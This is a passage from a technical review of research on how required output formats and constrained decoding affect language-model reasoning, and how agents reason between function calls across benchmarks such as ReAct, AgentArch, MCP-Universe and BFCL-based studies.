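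A required format can also shorten reasoning without removing it. Lee and colleagues compared about 110,000 pairs of structured and free-text replies to the same questions, and the structured reply was shorter in 71% of pairs. Correct free-text answers were most likely to become wrong where the format had shortened or lengthened the reply the most. At those extremes, over 40% of correct answers became wrong. Some of these changes would have happened without any format, because they sampled each reply once at a setting that makes answers vary.

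**Competition for capacity** has weaker support. The best evidence for it is GPT-4o-mini, which lost 28 points under the full schema without ever hitting the token limit. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens increased its score only from 34% to 36%. Its replies were longer than in free text, so it wasn't writing less.

The full schema also split the solution into steps that each required a numerical result, and many of the extra tokens went into fields that don't help solve the problem. Either could lower accuracy even if tracking brackets took no effort. Fan acknowledges that the schemas differ in length, number of fields and nesting, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

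Fan also classified 81 problems that a model solved in free text but got wrong under the full schema. Haiku's most common error was omitting the reasoning, in 20 of 35 cases, though many of those replies had probably been cut off. In 12 of GPT-4o's 21 cases, the approach was right but the arithmetic was wrong. GPT-4o-mini's 25 errors were spread about evenly over omitted reasoning, wrong approaches and arithmetic. Competition for capacity would cause arithmetic mistakes, but so would shorter working.

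Across models and tasks, the loss tends to grow as the task gets harder for the model. In Fan's results, models that scored above 90% in free text lost little, and those below 70% lost the most. But Sonnet and Haiku scored almost the same in free text on the hard maths problems and behaved very differently under JSON. Fan attributes this to Sonnet having more room to spare, since it used a median of 94 tokens on problems that both models solved, compared with Haiku's 665. This difference in token use is a good reason to expect Haiku to hit a token limit first, but it doesn't show that JSON takes up some other kind of capacity.

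Fan also argues that a required format can hurt reasoning even in frontier models. On 133 AIME problems, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% in free text and 91.0% under JSON, a difference of seven problems. It solved ten problems only in free text and three only under JSON, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about 9% of the time.

Opus's 4.0-point loss on GPQA Diamond wasn't significant either. Combining the two tests gives a significant result, but Fan decided to combine them after seeing the data, and the result was no longer significant when a third benchmark was added. A loss of a few points for strong models on very hard problems is plausible, but these results don't establish it. With extended thinking on, the AIME gap narrowed to 2.3 points.

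### Studies that found no effect

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached the most reassuring conclusion in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, finding no causal effect of format in 43 of 48 scenarios. They ran GPT-4o on eight tasks, including maths, credit decisions and code, with the same two-part template for free text, JSON, XML and YAML. They also varied the wording of the instructions and used statistical tests to decide whether the format, the wording, both or neither affected the answers.

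Those 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons, eight tasks with three formats each, counted once at a 5% significance level and once at 10%. At the 5% level, two comparisons showed an effect of format, and chance alone would produce about one if format never mattered. Scores fell from 99.2% to 96.5% on Shuffled Objects in JSON and rose from 94.0% to 97.7% on the last-letter task in YAML.

A nonsignificant result doesn't rule out a real effect. On OpsEval, a test of computer operations knowledge, accuracy rose from 25.0% in free text to 33.0% in JSON, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. The test was probably too small to detect even a large effect. Several of the other tasks were too easy to reveal much of a loss. GPT-4o, for example, already scored around 95% on GSM8K.

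The null result is consistent with Fan's findings. In Fan's tests, GPT-4o lost nothing on hard maths with one reasoning field and one answer field, the kind of template Yuan and colleagues used, but it lost 14 points under the full schema. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, small models were more sensitive, with effects in 7 of 24 scenarios, while the reasoning model o3 was consistently resilient. Getting the JSON through function calls gave better answers than asking for it in the prompt on five of the eight tasks.

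A model's training may also matter. *The Hidden Cost of Structure* (Schall and de Melo) compared 11 models and found that base models, which have learned to predict text but not to follow instructions, often did better with constrained decoding. Instruction-tuned models often did worse on tasks where they had to write out an answer. Base models may gain because they have more trouble producing a usable answer without the constraint.

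### Small models and valid calls with wrong arguments

*The Constraint Tax* covers models small enough to run on a phone or laptop. In 15,000 test replies from three such models, enforcing an answer-only schema raised the share of valid replies from 61.5% to 100% but lowered the share of correct answers from 19.7% to 11.0%.

The change was smaller for software that can only use valid JSON. When only answers in the required format counted, accuracy was 12.0% without enforcement and 11.0% with it. But valid replies with wrong answers rose from 49.5% to 88.9% of all replies. One of the three models, SmolLM2-1.7B, did better under the schema because its unconstrained JSON was poor.

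A calendar test came closer to real function calling. Qwen2.5-1.5B had to turn a meeting request into a call with the right date, time, duration, attendee and topic. When the prompt asked for the call in JSON, every reply was valid and 91.5% were correct. When the decoder enforced the schema, every reply was still valid but only 48.0% were correct. Almost all the failures were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

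This result is puzzling because the model had little to reason about and was already writing valid calls. If the decoder had accepted everything the validity check accepted, blocking tokens shouldn't have turned right answers into wrong ones. The decoder may have required a field order or spacing that the model wouldn't have chosen. The paper doesn't test this, so the result may reflect one decoder setup more than schemas in general. Either way, the two systems would look identical to a developer who logs only whether calls are valid.

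### Keeping the reasoning

The remedies all let the model reason before it commits to an answer. They differ in where the reasoning goes and how many extra tokens or calls it takes.

| Remedy | Result | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|
| Two-pass formatting (Lee and colleagues) | Better in 42 of 72 comparisons with one pass, worse in 2; average gain 6.8 points | A second call; about twice the tokens |
| Thinking before a single reply (Lee and colleagues) | Better in 43 of 72, worse in 11; average gain 9.2 points | Thinking tokens |
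| Reasoning field before the answer (Fan) | GPT-4o: 58.7%, against 17.0% with the answer alone | The tokens in the field |
| Reason first, then JSON, in one reply (Fan) | Haiku: 82.0%, against 54.3% with the full schema from the start | The answer written out twice |

In Lee and colleagues' tests, two-pass formatting was the safer choice, but thinking was more powerful. Thinking helped most on maths, had mixed results on ZebraLogic, and didn't reliably help with writing, where two-pass formatting recovered much of the lost quality.

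The second pass can change the answer as well as its format. On GPQA, two-pass replies often scored higher than the free text they came from, by as much as 8 points. But Qwen3-8B's score on ZebraLogic fell 36 points after a second pass with a LaTeX grammar in the prompt and no examples. If the free text already gives the correct revenue answer, "West, 174", an evaluator should check that the second pass reports the same region and total.

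**A reasoning field** is the remedy that adds the least overhead, because the model still makes one call and writes one reply. Fan's results suggest that it recovers all the loss for the larger models and nearly all for GPT-4o-mini, as long as the field comes before the answer and the schema stays small. Adding more fields for analysis can undo the gain.

**Reasoning first in the same reply** also worked well in Fan's test, where the prompt told the model to solve the problem in ordinary text and then reformat the solution as JSON. This recovered 80% of Haiku's loss and 87% of GPT-4o-mini's, and GPT-4o scored slightly higher than with plain chain-of-thought. But the prompt also used a much shorter schema, with only three main fields. Part of the recovery probably came from dropping the other fields, since the short schema with a reasoning field did just as well when the model wrote JSON from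 the start.

The model can write **free text until a trigger**, when the decoder switches it to the required format. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) introduced this method, InWriting, in *Thinking Before Constraining* and tested it with triggers such as an opening brace or the token that ends a reply. It added 10 to 20 tokens per reply.

They compared it with Tam and colleagues' two-pass results for the same models, in which Claude 3 Haiku extracted the answers:

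| Task | Model | Two passes | Free text until a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Llama-3-8B | 74.7% | 77.9% |
| GSM8K | Gemma-2-9B | 86.5% | 86.9% |
| Last letters | Llama-3-8B | 70.1% | 69.1% |
| Last letters | Gemma-2-9B | 56.8% | 65.9% |
| Shuffled Objects | Llama-3-8B | 27.0% | 39.0% |
| Shuffled Objects | Gemma-2-9B | 49.4% | 50.8% |

The larger gains probably come from better answer extraction, not better reasoning. In one example, Llama worked out that Bob was dancing with Helga but never gave the letter of that option, which the question required. With the schema enforced at the end, it wrote the same reasoning and then gave the right letter. The choice of trigger also matters, because if an opening brace is a trigger, a model that writes a mathematical set in the middle of its working would have to answer immediately.

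**CRANE** (Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) can switch repeatedly between free and constrained text. The model marks the start and end of each structured passage with delimiters, and the decoder enforces a grammar only between them. This would suit a solution that alternates between explanation and formal expressions, such as a growth rate followed by a formula. According to Nguyen and colleagues, CRANE needs carefully written examples in the prompt and extra processing to read the final output, which makes it harder to set up than a single switch to constrained text at the end.

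Banerjee and colleagues also give a theoretical reason to leave room for reasoning. As Lee and colleagues summarise it, they prove that a model limited to a finite set of outputs, with no reasoning tokens, can only solve problems in a class called TC⁰, which a circuit can solve in a fixed number of parallel steps however long the input is. Written reasoning removes this limit. The proof does not show how many points a particular model will lose on a problem as short as the revenue task.

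In draft-conditioned decoding (Reddy and colleagues, 2026), the model first writes a free-form draft, and the decoder then produces the structured answer conditioned on that draft. This resembles two-pass formatting with constrained decoding in the second pass, and it adds similar overhead because the model must write both the draft and the answer.

*The Constraint Tax* tests a similar idea on four small models. Solving the problem first and then putting the answer in the required format gave 40.7% accuracy, compared with 26.8% for an enforced answer-only schema, and all the replies were valid. A schema with a short rationale before the answer reached 36.5%. The test had only 20 examples per task type, so the ranking of the two remedies could easily change.

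Voting over many sampled answers is another reason to separate the two steps. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) asked models for one-word answers to open questions such as "Name a tree". Requiring a serialization format made the answers less varied on average and pushed them towards the most common choice. The shift was individually significant for six of the 44 models. These questions have no single correct answer, so the result doesn't show that voting would work worse on the revenue task. A developer who wants to vote over varied lines of reasoning can avoid the risk by sampling them in free text and converting only the winning answer to JSON.

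## Reasoning between function calls

A model reasons once when a question takes a single reply, but an agent that has to fetch data, such as revenue figures from a database, can reason before each call and after each result. The developer can ask for this reasoning in the prompt, rely on the model's training to produce it, or prevent it.

### The ReAct loop

Yao and colleagues, who proposed ReAct, describe an agent that receives an observation oₜ at step t and then picks an action aₜ from a set A. Its choice depends on everything that has happened so far:

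cₜ = (o₁, a₁, …, oₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, oₜ)

ReAct enlarges the set of actions from A to A ∪ L, where L contains every possible piece of text. An action from L is called a thought. It changes nothing outside the model and returns no observation, but it is added to the context, where it can influence the next action. On the revenue task, the thought "I should compare rates" requires no database lookup but makes a call to `percent_change` more likely.

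*ReAct: Synergizing Reasoning and Acting in Language Models* tested PaLM 540B on HotpotQA and on FEVER, a set of claims to check against Wikipedia. The model could search for a page, look up a string on it, or finish with an answer. The prompt included six worked examples for HotpotQA and three for FEVER. The actions-only baseline used the same examples with the written reasoning removed.

| Method | HotpotQA | FEVER |
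|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, no lookups | 29.4% | 56.3% |
| Vote over 21 chains, no lookups | 33.4% | 60.4% |
| Actions only | 25.7% | 58.9% |
| ReAct | 27.4% | 60.9% |
| Best mix of ReAct and voting | 35.1% | 64.6% |

Adding thoughts between actions raised ReAct's scores by about 2 points on both HotpotQA and FEVER, but on HotpotQA it still did worse than chain-of-thought prompting without access to Wikipedia. The best combination on HotpotQA ran ReAct first and used a majority vote over several chains of thought if ReAct had no answer after seven steps. On FEVER, the best combination took the vote first and switched to ReAct when fewer than half of the chains agreed on an answer.

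The researchers then read 50 right and 50 wrong HotpotQA answers from each method. Invented facts or reasoning explained 56% of chain-of-thought's failures and none of ReAct's. But reasoning errors explained 47% of ReAct's failures, compared with 16% of chain-of-thought's, and searches that returned nothing useful explained another 23% of ReAct's. The researchers attribute ReAct's reasoning errors to its fixed sequence of thought, action and observation, which leaves the model less freedom in how it reasons. The agent often repeated the same thought and action until it ran out of steps.

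Thoughts helped far more in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, and in WebShop, a simulated online shop. In both, the examples contained only occasional thoughts, and the model chose when to write one. With the best of six prompts, ReAct completed 71% of ALFWorld games and the actions-only agent completed 45%. In WebShop the figures were 40.0% and 30.1%. Without thoughts, the ALFWorld agent failed to split the goal into parts or lost track of what it had done.

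*On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributes the ALFWorld results to the close similarity between the examples in the prompt and the test task. It reports that trivial changes to the examples, such as using synonyms, affected performance. Similarity can't fully explain the original gap, because both of the 2022 agents saw the same examples and the one with thoughts performed better in all six pairs of prompts. The criticism matters more for later work, since many developers now write ReAct prompts with no worked examples.

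### Direct calls and hidden reasoning

A ReAct agent writes its actions as ordinary text in a layout the developer invented, and the developer's program has to parse them. Direct function calling uses the format the model learned in training, so the provider can enforce the schema in strict mode, which it can't do for free-text actions.

Reasoning models blur the distinction. They can reason in a trace, make a call, and write another trace after reading the result. This is the ReAct loop with the thoughts moved out of the visible reply. It depends on the developer sending the earlier reasoning back with each result, as the providers require, because otherwise the model would see its calls without the reasons for them. Forced function calling can remove the reasoning altogether. Agents that use function calling may therefore reason at length or not at all.

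In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?*, Żywot, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the reasoning trace by switching Qwen3's thinking mode on and off. The functions covered web search, Python code and file reading.

| Qwen3-8B as a single agent | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No functions, no thinking | 4.8% | 44.9% | 18.3% | 4.0% |
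| No functions, thinking | 8.5% | 50.0% | 36.7% | 6.0% |
| Functions, no thinking | 15.2% | 39.9% | 20.0% | 10.5% |
| Functions, thinking | 21.8% | 45.5% | 40.0% | 13.0% |

On GAIA, where the model has to find information, combining functions with thinking raised the score by more than the sum of their separate gains. On GPQA, functions lowered the score by about 5 points with or without thinking, because search results sometimes led the model away from a correct answer it would have given from memory.

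They also split the work between an orchestrator, which plans and delegates, and three sub-agents that each handle one kind of function. GAIA accuracy rose from 12.7% to 23.0% when only the orchestrator reasoned, and to 15.8% when only the sub-agents did. Reasoning in the orchestrator also cut the average number of calls per question from 2.7 to 1.1, so it added only 0.6 seconds, compared with 6.1 seconds for reasoning in the sub-agents. These are small models with low scores, but the pattern makes sense because choosing the next step takes more thought than running one search.

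### Eighteen agent designs on two office workflows

*AgentArch* (Bogavelli, Subramani and Sharma, 2025) compared ReAct with direct function calling on two business processes, each with 60 requests. In the simpler one, the agent has eight functions and decides on an employee's request for time off by counting days, checking the leave balance and applying the company's rules. In the harder one, it has 31 functions and routes customer requests, answers the easy ones and escalates the rest. The functions return long, messy records like those of real company systems. An attempt succeeds only if the agent calls every required function, gets every argument right and reaches the right decision. Extra read-only calls don't count against it.

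The designs varied in four ways:

- One agent did everything, or an orchestrator assigned work to specialists. The specialists either went through the orchestrator for help or contacted each other directly.
- The agents used ReAct or direct function calling.
- They saw the full record of earlier calls or only a summary.
- They had two extra "thinking tools" or did not.

The summary option applied only to function calling, so there were 12 function-calling designs and 6 ReAct designs. The researchers ran every request eight times under each design. This table gives the results for time off:

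| Model | Average over 18 designs | Best design | Style of the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 48.2% | 70.8% | Function calling, one agent |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 49.0% | 68.5% | Function calling, orchestrator |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 38.8% | 67.1% | Function calling, orchestrator |
| o3-mini | 15.5% | 56.7% | Function calling, one agent |
| GPT-4o | 31.4% | 53.5% | Function calling, orchestrator |
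| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.1% | 12.2% | ReAct, one agent |

Function calling generally won, and ReAct did worst when several agents used it. The reasoning model o3-mini scored 56.7% as a single agent with function calling but 1.3% with ReAct under an orchestrator. Llama did better with ReAct but barely worked at all. GPT-4.1-mini also did better with ReAct as a single agent, scoring 41.5% to 51.2% compared with 19.8% to 35.4% for function calling, although its best result came from function calling under an orchestrator. There were twice as many function-calling designs as ReAct designs, so comparing best scores also gave function calling more chances to win.

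Models other than GPT-4o invented functions, agents or arguments only under ReAct. Claude Sonnet 4 did so in about 36% of runs when several agents used ReAct, and never in any other design. Bogavelli and colleagues suggest that training on function-calling schemas protects models from such errors, but not when they use a format they weren't trained on.

The prompts may also help explain ReAct's poor results. The ReAct prompt listed the functions as text and required a JSON reply with a thought, an action and an observation for each step. It described the observation as the "expected result of the tool execution" and allowed several steps in one reply. In the original ReAct loop, the observation comes from outside software. A model that followed the prompt's template literally on the revenue task could make up a growth rate and plan its next call around it. The sample JSON is also invalid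 because it lacks a comma. The ReAct agents therefore differed from the function-calling agents in their call format and the source of their observations, as well as in whether they reasoned.

The thinking tools show that reasoning itself wasn't the problem. The two tools, `math` and `synthesize_collected_information`, don't run any code. The model writes its reasoning as the argument, and the software returns the same text. In one example, the model calls `math` but does the addition itself, working out that a leave request covers the 29 days of February 2024 and two days in March, 31 in all.

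These tools raised GPT-4.1's score on time off from 48.5% to 70.8% when it worked as a single agent with summarised memory. GPT-4o rose from 26.9% to 39.0% as a single agent. o3-mini gained less than a point, as one would expect of a model that already reasons before it calls. GPT-4.1 had the largest gain, and it wrote its reasoning inside the familiar function-call format, so the study's best "function calling" result also reflects reasoning between calls.

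On customer routing, the thinking tools made little difference for any model. Claude Sonnet 4 scored highest, at 35.3%, with a single function-calling agent, and at least 33.3% with its other single-agent function-calling designs. The other models scored mostly in single digits, except GPT-4.1 and o3-mini. On both workflows, no design gave an agent more than a 6.34% chance of succeeding on a request in all eight attempts.

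The scores are low in large part because the scoring is strict. With function calling under an orchestrator, GPT-4.1 reached the right final decision on 97% to 99% of customer requests, compared with 79% to 86% as a single agent, yet its average score across all designs was 16.1%. It usually chose the right destination for the request but still missed a required call or got an argument wrong. Final-decision accuracy could be enough for someone who needs only the answer to an analysis, but not for a company whose agent has to file the request correctly.

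Bogavelli and colleagues list further limits. They tested two workflows, all at temperature 0, and o3-mini was the only reasoning model.

### When the better loop depends on the model

The Model Context Protocol, introduced by Anthropic, is an open standard for connecting models to outside software and data. *MCP-Universe* (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) introduces 231 tasks that use 11 real servers, including Google Maps, GitHub and Yahoo Finance, with 133 functions in total. Programs check the results and fetch live data where the right answer changes over time. Most of the paper's experiments use ReAct, but it also tests two models with a commercial agent.

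| Model | Agent | All tasks | Financial analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | ReAct | 29.4% | 55.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Cursor | 26.4% | 55.0% |
| o3 | ReAct | 26.4% | 40.0% |
| o3 | OpenAI Agent SDK | 31.6% | 60.0% |

Cursor is a coding product with its own agent, and the SDK is OpenAI's toolkit for building agents. ReAct's win over Cursor is weak evidence about reasoning because the whole difference comes from web search, where ReAct solved 12 of 55 tasks and Cursor solved 4. Luo and colleagues think Cursor may have relied on its built-in tools there instead of the benchmark's servers. On the other 176 tasks, Cursor solved 57 and ReAct 56.

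With o3, the SDK solved 12 more tasks than ReAct, a gap that is harder to dismiss. Eight of those were among the 40 financial analysis tasks, the closest in the benchmark to the revenue task. A ReAct prompt requires a reasoning model to write visible thoughts in a prescribed layout in addition to its own reasoning, and some of these models handled prescribed layouts badly. o3 passed 73.5% of the answer format checks and Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 51.3%, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 with thinking off passed more than 95%. The open reasoning model GPT-OSS-120B couldn't follow the ReAct prompt at all, so the researchers ran it on the SDK. Still, GPT-5 had the best score in the benchmark, 43.7%, under ReAct, and the researchers didn't try it with another agent.

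Some failures came from function rules the model had never seen, not from the loop, and more reasoning before the call doesn't supply those rules. For example, the function that fetches stock prices needs different start and end dates, but models often supplied the same date twice. Letting the model try out the functions before the task raised Claude Sonnet 4's score on financial analysis from 55.0% to 62.5%, or three more tasks, but did not improve GPT-4.1's score there.

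Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM-based agents for single-cell omics analysis*, tested agents on work that researchers do. Single-cell omics measures molecules, such as the products of active genes, one cell at a time. In each of the 50 tasks, the agent must analyze a real dataset with an established software package, and a reference script supplies the expected result. The agent writes and runs code, looks up documentation and corrects its errors. The study ran eight models in three frameworks. ReAct used a single agent, while LangGraph and AutoGen divided the work among several. The study did not include a direct function-calling agent, so it compares ReAct with teams of agents.

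Grok 3 beta under ReAct had the highest total score, which combines 17 measures, some judged by language models. ReAct agents were 12% to 18% more accurate in looking up documentation but needed two to three times as many rounds. DeepSeek-V3 failed completely under ReAct because it never triggered a function properly, and the agent treated the task as finished. Even the best agents rarely reproduced the reference results. The highest consistency score was around 0.4, which Liu and colleagues interpret to mean that most tasks either failed or matched only in part.

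They then tested the agents with parts removed, using Grok 3 beta. Without instructions to plan first, AutoGen did worse and ReAct did better, although both needed many more rounds. Without the documentation lookup, ReAct's success rate fell by 26 points and AutoGen's by 14. The largest loss came when AutoGen runs had to stop at their first code error, which left the agents unable to complete even simple tasks. The researchers couldn't test this on ReAct, because its loop consists of correcting itself after a result.

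Code quality predicted success, but plan quality didn't. A typical failure was leaving gene names in a form that the next package couldn't match. DeepSeek-R1 in AutoGen planned as well as the best models, but its success rate was 66% lower. Sprague and colleagues found something similar for maths, where working through a plan mattered more than having one. On this kind of task, reasoning about each result as it comes back seems to help more than planning at the start.

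### How much reasoning one call needs

In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) varied how much a model reasons before a single function call. Each of the 200 tasks, taken from BFCL, gives a request and two to four candidate functions, and the model has to choose one and fill in its arguments. The prompt asked the main model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, to think step by step within a token limit. The program cut off the reasoning at that limit, and a fixed line then prompted the model to write the function call in JSON.

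| Reasoning tokens | Correct | Invented function | Wrong function from the list | Right function, wrong arguments | No readable JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 44.0% | 3.0% | 30.5% | 19.5% | 3.0% |
| 32 | 64.0% | 2.5% | 1.5% | 32.0% | 0.0% |
| 64 | 58.0% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 38.5% | 0.0% |
| 128 | 51.5% | 8.5% | 10.5% | 29.0% | 0.5% |
| 256 | 25.0% | 18.0% | 28.0% | 27.5% | 1.5% |
| 512 | 22.5% | 20.0% | 32.5% | 23.5% | 1.5% |

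Thirty-two tokens is about one sentence. The model usually used it to work out which function it needed, but its choice of arguments didn't improve. When it picked the right function, it also got the arguments right 69% of the time with no reasoning and 67% with 32 tokens. In a finer-grained test on 100 of the tasks, 8 to 16 tokens worked best.

This led Qi to a template that makes the model name the function first. On the revenue task, a completed template would be:

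```
Function: percent_change
Key args: before=[40, 80, 25], after=[46, 88, 30]
```

The prompt ends just after "Function:", so the model must write a function name next. The template matched the accuracy of 32 tokens of free reasoning, at 64.0% on the 1.5B model and 83.0% on the 7B model, and no final call named an invented function. Sixteen tokens of free reasoning did better, at 71.5% and 84.5%, but a developer would have to run tests to find that length.

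Qi also tried forcing the function name with a form of constrained decoding after 32 tokens of free reasoning. The 7B model scored 63.5%, well below the template, and every failure was in the arguments. Qi attributes this to the model behaving differently when a program inserts the function name than when the model writes it. But a model's next-token probabilities depend only on the preceding tokens, not on who wrote them. The inserted text may have been split into different tokens from those the model would have produced. The result is a reason to test a home-made decoder carefully, but weak evidence against constrained decoding in general.

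The collapse at 256 tokens is the most striking result and the least certain to generalize. Qwen2.5 never stopped before the limit, whether the limit was 32 tokens or 512. Qi concludes that the program didn't push the model past a natural stopping point, because the model had none. It seems just as likely that the model had finished reasoning and kept generating text. In some 32-token runs, the 7B model had already begun writing its JSON answer during the reasoning phase, and some of its malformed arguments contain the start of a new, made-up question. On a task about weather data, the 1.5B model called `photosynthesis.process` after 256 tokens, which would fit its having drifted into a different question. Microsoft's 3.8B Phi-3-mini ended its reasoning early in 68% of cases at the 256-token limit. Its score fell from 86.0% at 32 tokens to 66.5% at 256, but stayed far above the 29.5% it scored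 with no reasoning.

Repeating the JSON instruction after the reasoning didn't prevent the collapse, which rules out the simplest explanation, that the model had forgotten the format.

The three models have 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, none was trained to reason at length, and each task needs one call. Qi says that reasoning models may do best with well over 32 tokens, but didn't test any. With a single call, the model has no earlier results to interpret and no later steps to plan, which are the jobs that gave the orchestrator its advantage in Żywot and colleagues' experiments. The study supports a short, fixed reasoning step for a small model that routes requests to functions, but it doesn't justify turning down the effort setting on a frontier model that is working through a database.

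### Deciding whether to call at all

An agent has to decide whether it needs a function before it chooses one. A model can add 40, 80 and 25 unaided, but it can't know an unpublished revenue figure. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, built tasks of both kinds and tested four Qwen3 models and two Llama models on them. The easy tasks include 20 + 20 and the capital of France, and the hard ones include arithmetic with numbers in the trillions and facts about invented places.

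The models called functions far too often. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling the models that functions were expensive reduced the number of calls, but it also removed calls that the hard tasks needed. With Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell about two and a half times as much per avoided call on hard tasks as on easy ones.

Asking the models to reason first about whether they needed a function helped somewhat on easy tasks. But accuracy fell from 79.5% to 31.2% for the 8B Llama model and from 83.1% to 47.9% for the 70B Llama model, because they wrote that they would call a function and then never produced a valid call. DeepSeek-V3 failed in a similar way in the omics tests.

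The researchers then looked at the models' hidden states, the internal numbers that a model computes as it reads the prompt. They trained a linear classifier on 900 tasks to predict, from the state just before the first token of the reply, whether the model would fail without a function. Its AUROC was between 0.89 and 0.96. AUROC is the chance that the classifier gives a higher score to a random task that needs a function than to a random one that doesn't, so guessing would give 0.5. The AUROC stayed above 0.8 within each difficulty level, so the classifier wasn't just telling easy tasks from hard ones.

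They used the classifier to start the model's reply with a sentence such as "I can solve this directly without using a tool." This cut calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7 points. The information about whether to call a tool was therefore present before any reasoning, and the models made poor use of it when they wrote out their own assessment. It is generous to say that the models "know" when to call, since the classifier needed training on labelled tasks to find the signal.

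Gong, Han and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?*, located the decision to call a function more precisely. In Qwen3-8B with thinking off, a call begins with a special marker, so the first token of the reply shows whether the model will call. They wrote pairs of coding requests that differed in one verb, such as "write" and "discuss", and kept 500 pairs in which the verb changed the decision. They then averaged the difference between the model's internal activations on the two kinds of request to get a vector. Adding this vector to the activations on the "discuss" requests made the model call a function every time, and subtracting it from those on the "write" requests stopped every call.

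The same vector worked, though less reliably, in long customer-service sessions with 16 to 43 functions. Subtracting it stopped 36.7% of calls, and adding it produced a call at 70.0% of the points where the model would otherwise have replied in text. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect.

Most of the tendency to call functions came from the prompt's standard text. With the full set of instructions, the probability of a call was about 0.85 for a neutrally worded request and 0.004 for one with a verb like "discuss". The template that describes the call format was enough to create the tendency on its own, and deleting it nearly eliminated calls. Evaluators should therefore word requests carefully, because "discuss regional growth" might get an answer from memory where "calculate regional growth" would get a database lookup, and the two scores would then differ for a reason unrelated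 to analytical ability.

### Skipped lookups and invented functions

Reasoning can lead a model to skip a function call it needs. Żywot and colleagues found cases in which the orchestrator solved the whole problem in its trace without looking anything up, or concluded without trying that it couldn't reach a source. In others, it wrote a search query designed to confirm its existing assumption. On AIME, calls fell to zero once the orchestrator reasoned, and accuracy rose because competition maths needs no outside facts, but skipping calls is harmful when the answer is in a database.

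Reasoning may also make models invent functions. *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) compared models before and after their reasoning was strengthened by methods including reinforcement learning, training on another model's outputs, and switching on a thinking mode. Tool hallucination consistently rose as task performance improved, even when the extra training involved only maths. The experiments linked this increase more closely to reasoning itself than to reinforcement learning in general. The smallest model in Qi's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B, also invented more functions at 128 tokens and above.

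Żywot and colleagues describe a contrary case, in which thinking helped. Without thinking, an agent called a nonexistent video-analysis function 15 times, until it ran out of turns. With thinking on, it recognised that the function was missing and found the answer with one web search. One example can't outweigh a controlled study, but noticing a missing function takes reasoning too, and how often a model notices probably depends on its training.

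Strict mode prevents invented names, but it does not prevent an agent from skipping a lookup, and a skipped lookup leaves no error in the log. If an agent answers "West; 174" without reading the database, the answer looks the same as one from an agent that read it. An evaluator can detect a skipped lookup by changing the figures in the database between runs and checking whether the answer changes.

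## Handing exact calculation to tools

An agent that reads the right figures from a database still has to calculate with them, either in text or with software that gets the arithmetic exactly right. Written steps are usually enough for a problem as short as the revenue task, but the case for software gets stronger as the calculation gets longer.

### How small errors add up

If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any wrong step makes the answer wrong, then it answers an n-step problem correctly with probability pⁿ.

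| Each step right | 10 steps all right | 30 steps all right |
|---|---|---|
| 99.9% | 99% | 97% |
| 99% | 90% | 74% |
| 98% | 82% | 55% |
| 95% | 60% | 21% |

A model that gets 95% of single steps right would do well on a short test but fail almost four times in five on a 30-step calculation. If p is the accuracy on each step, the chance of success falls to one half after ln(0.5) / ln(p) steps, which is 14 steps at 95% accuracy, 69 at 99% and 693 at 99.9%. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) uses this to argue that accuracy gains too small to notice on short benchmarks can greatly lengthen the tasks a model can finish.

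The formula assumes that every step is equally hard, that errors are independent and that the model never corrects itself. Sinha and colleagues tested how well these assumptions hold on a task that needs no planning. They gave models a list of common words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. On each turn the model received one word, looked up its number and added that number to a running total.

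Nearly all the models got the first step right. But when they had to answer without written reasoning, even the best of the smaller open models, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, partly because of the models' own earlier mistakes. When the researchers planted wrong totals in the conversation, even very large models made more errors on later turns, though Qwen3 models with thinking switched on did not. The formula therefore overestimates how well a model does when it answers immediately, and it may underestimate a reasoning model that catches its own mistakes.

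### Letting the model write a program

In 2022, Gao, Madaan and colleagues introduced program-aided reasoning in *PAL*. The prompt contains solved problems whose solutions are written as code. The model writes a similar program for the new question, and a Python interpreter runs it. For the revenue task, the program could be:

```python
last = {"North": 40, "South": 80, "West": 25}
this = {"North": 46, "South": 88, "West": 30}
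growth = {r: this[r] / last[r] for r in last}
fastest = max(growth, key=growth.get)
total = sum(last.values()) * growth[fastest]
```

The interpreter returned West and 174. The model still decided to compare rates and start from last year's total, but it did no arithmetic.

If the company had 300 regions, a written solution would need about 600 divisions and additions, and a model that was 99.9% accurate on each step would get them all right only 55% of the time. The last three lines of the program would stay the same. The first two would grow, and the model could miscopy a figure into them, so an agent does better when the program reads the data from a file or database. Running code is now one of many functions an agent can call, and programmatic tool calling lets the code call the other functions too.

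### Twelve models on a swapping puzzle

*The Deterministic Horizon* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) measured how far models get without tools. In its main test, the model must turn one ordering of 8, 12 or 16 items into another by swapping neighbours. A puzzle's depth, which ranges from 1 to 60, is the smallest number of swaps that solves it. A program applies the model's swaps and checks whether the final order is exactly right.

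Guo and colleagues compared ordinary chain-of-thought with three changes to the prompt. They told the model how many swaps the shortest solution takes, encouraged it to reason for longer, or gave it a solver to call. The table shows accuracy on puzzles deeper than 20 swaps, and the depth at which each model's accuracy without the solver fell to 50%. They call this depth the deterministic horizon.

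| Model | Chain-of-thought | Told the number of swaps | With the solver | Horizon (swaps) |
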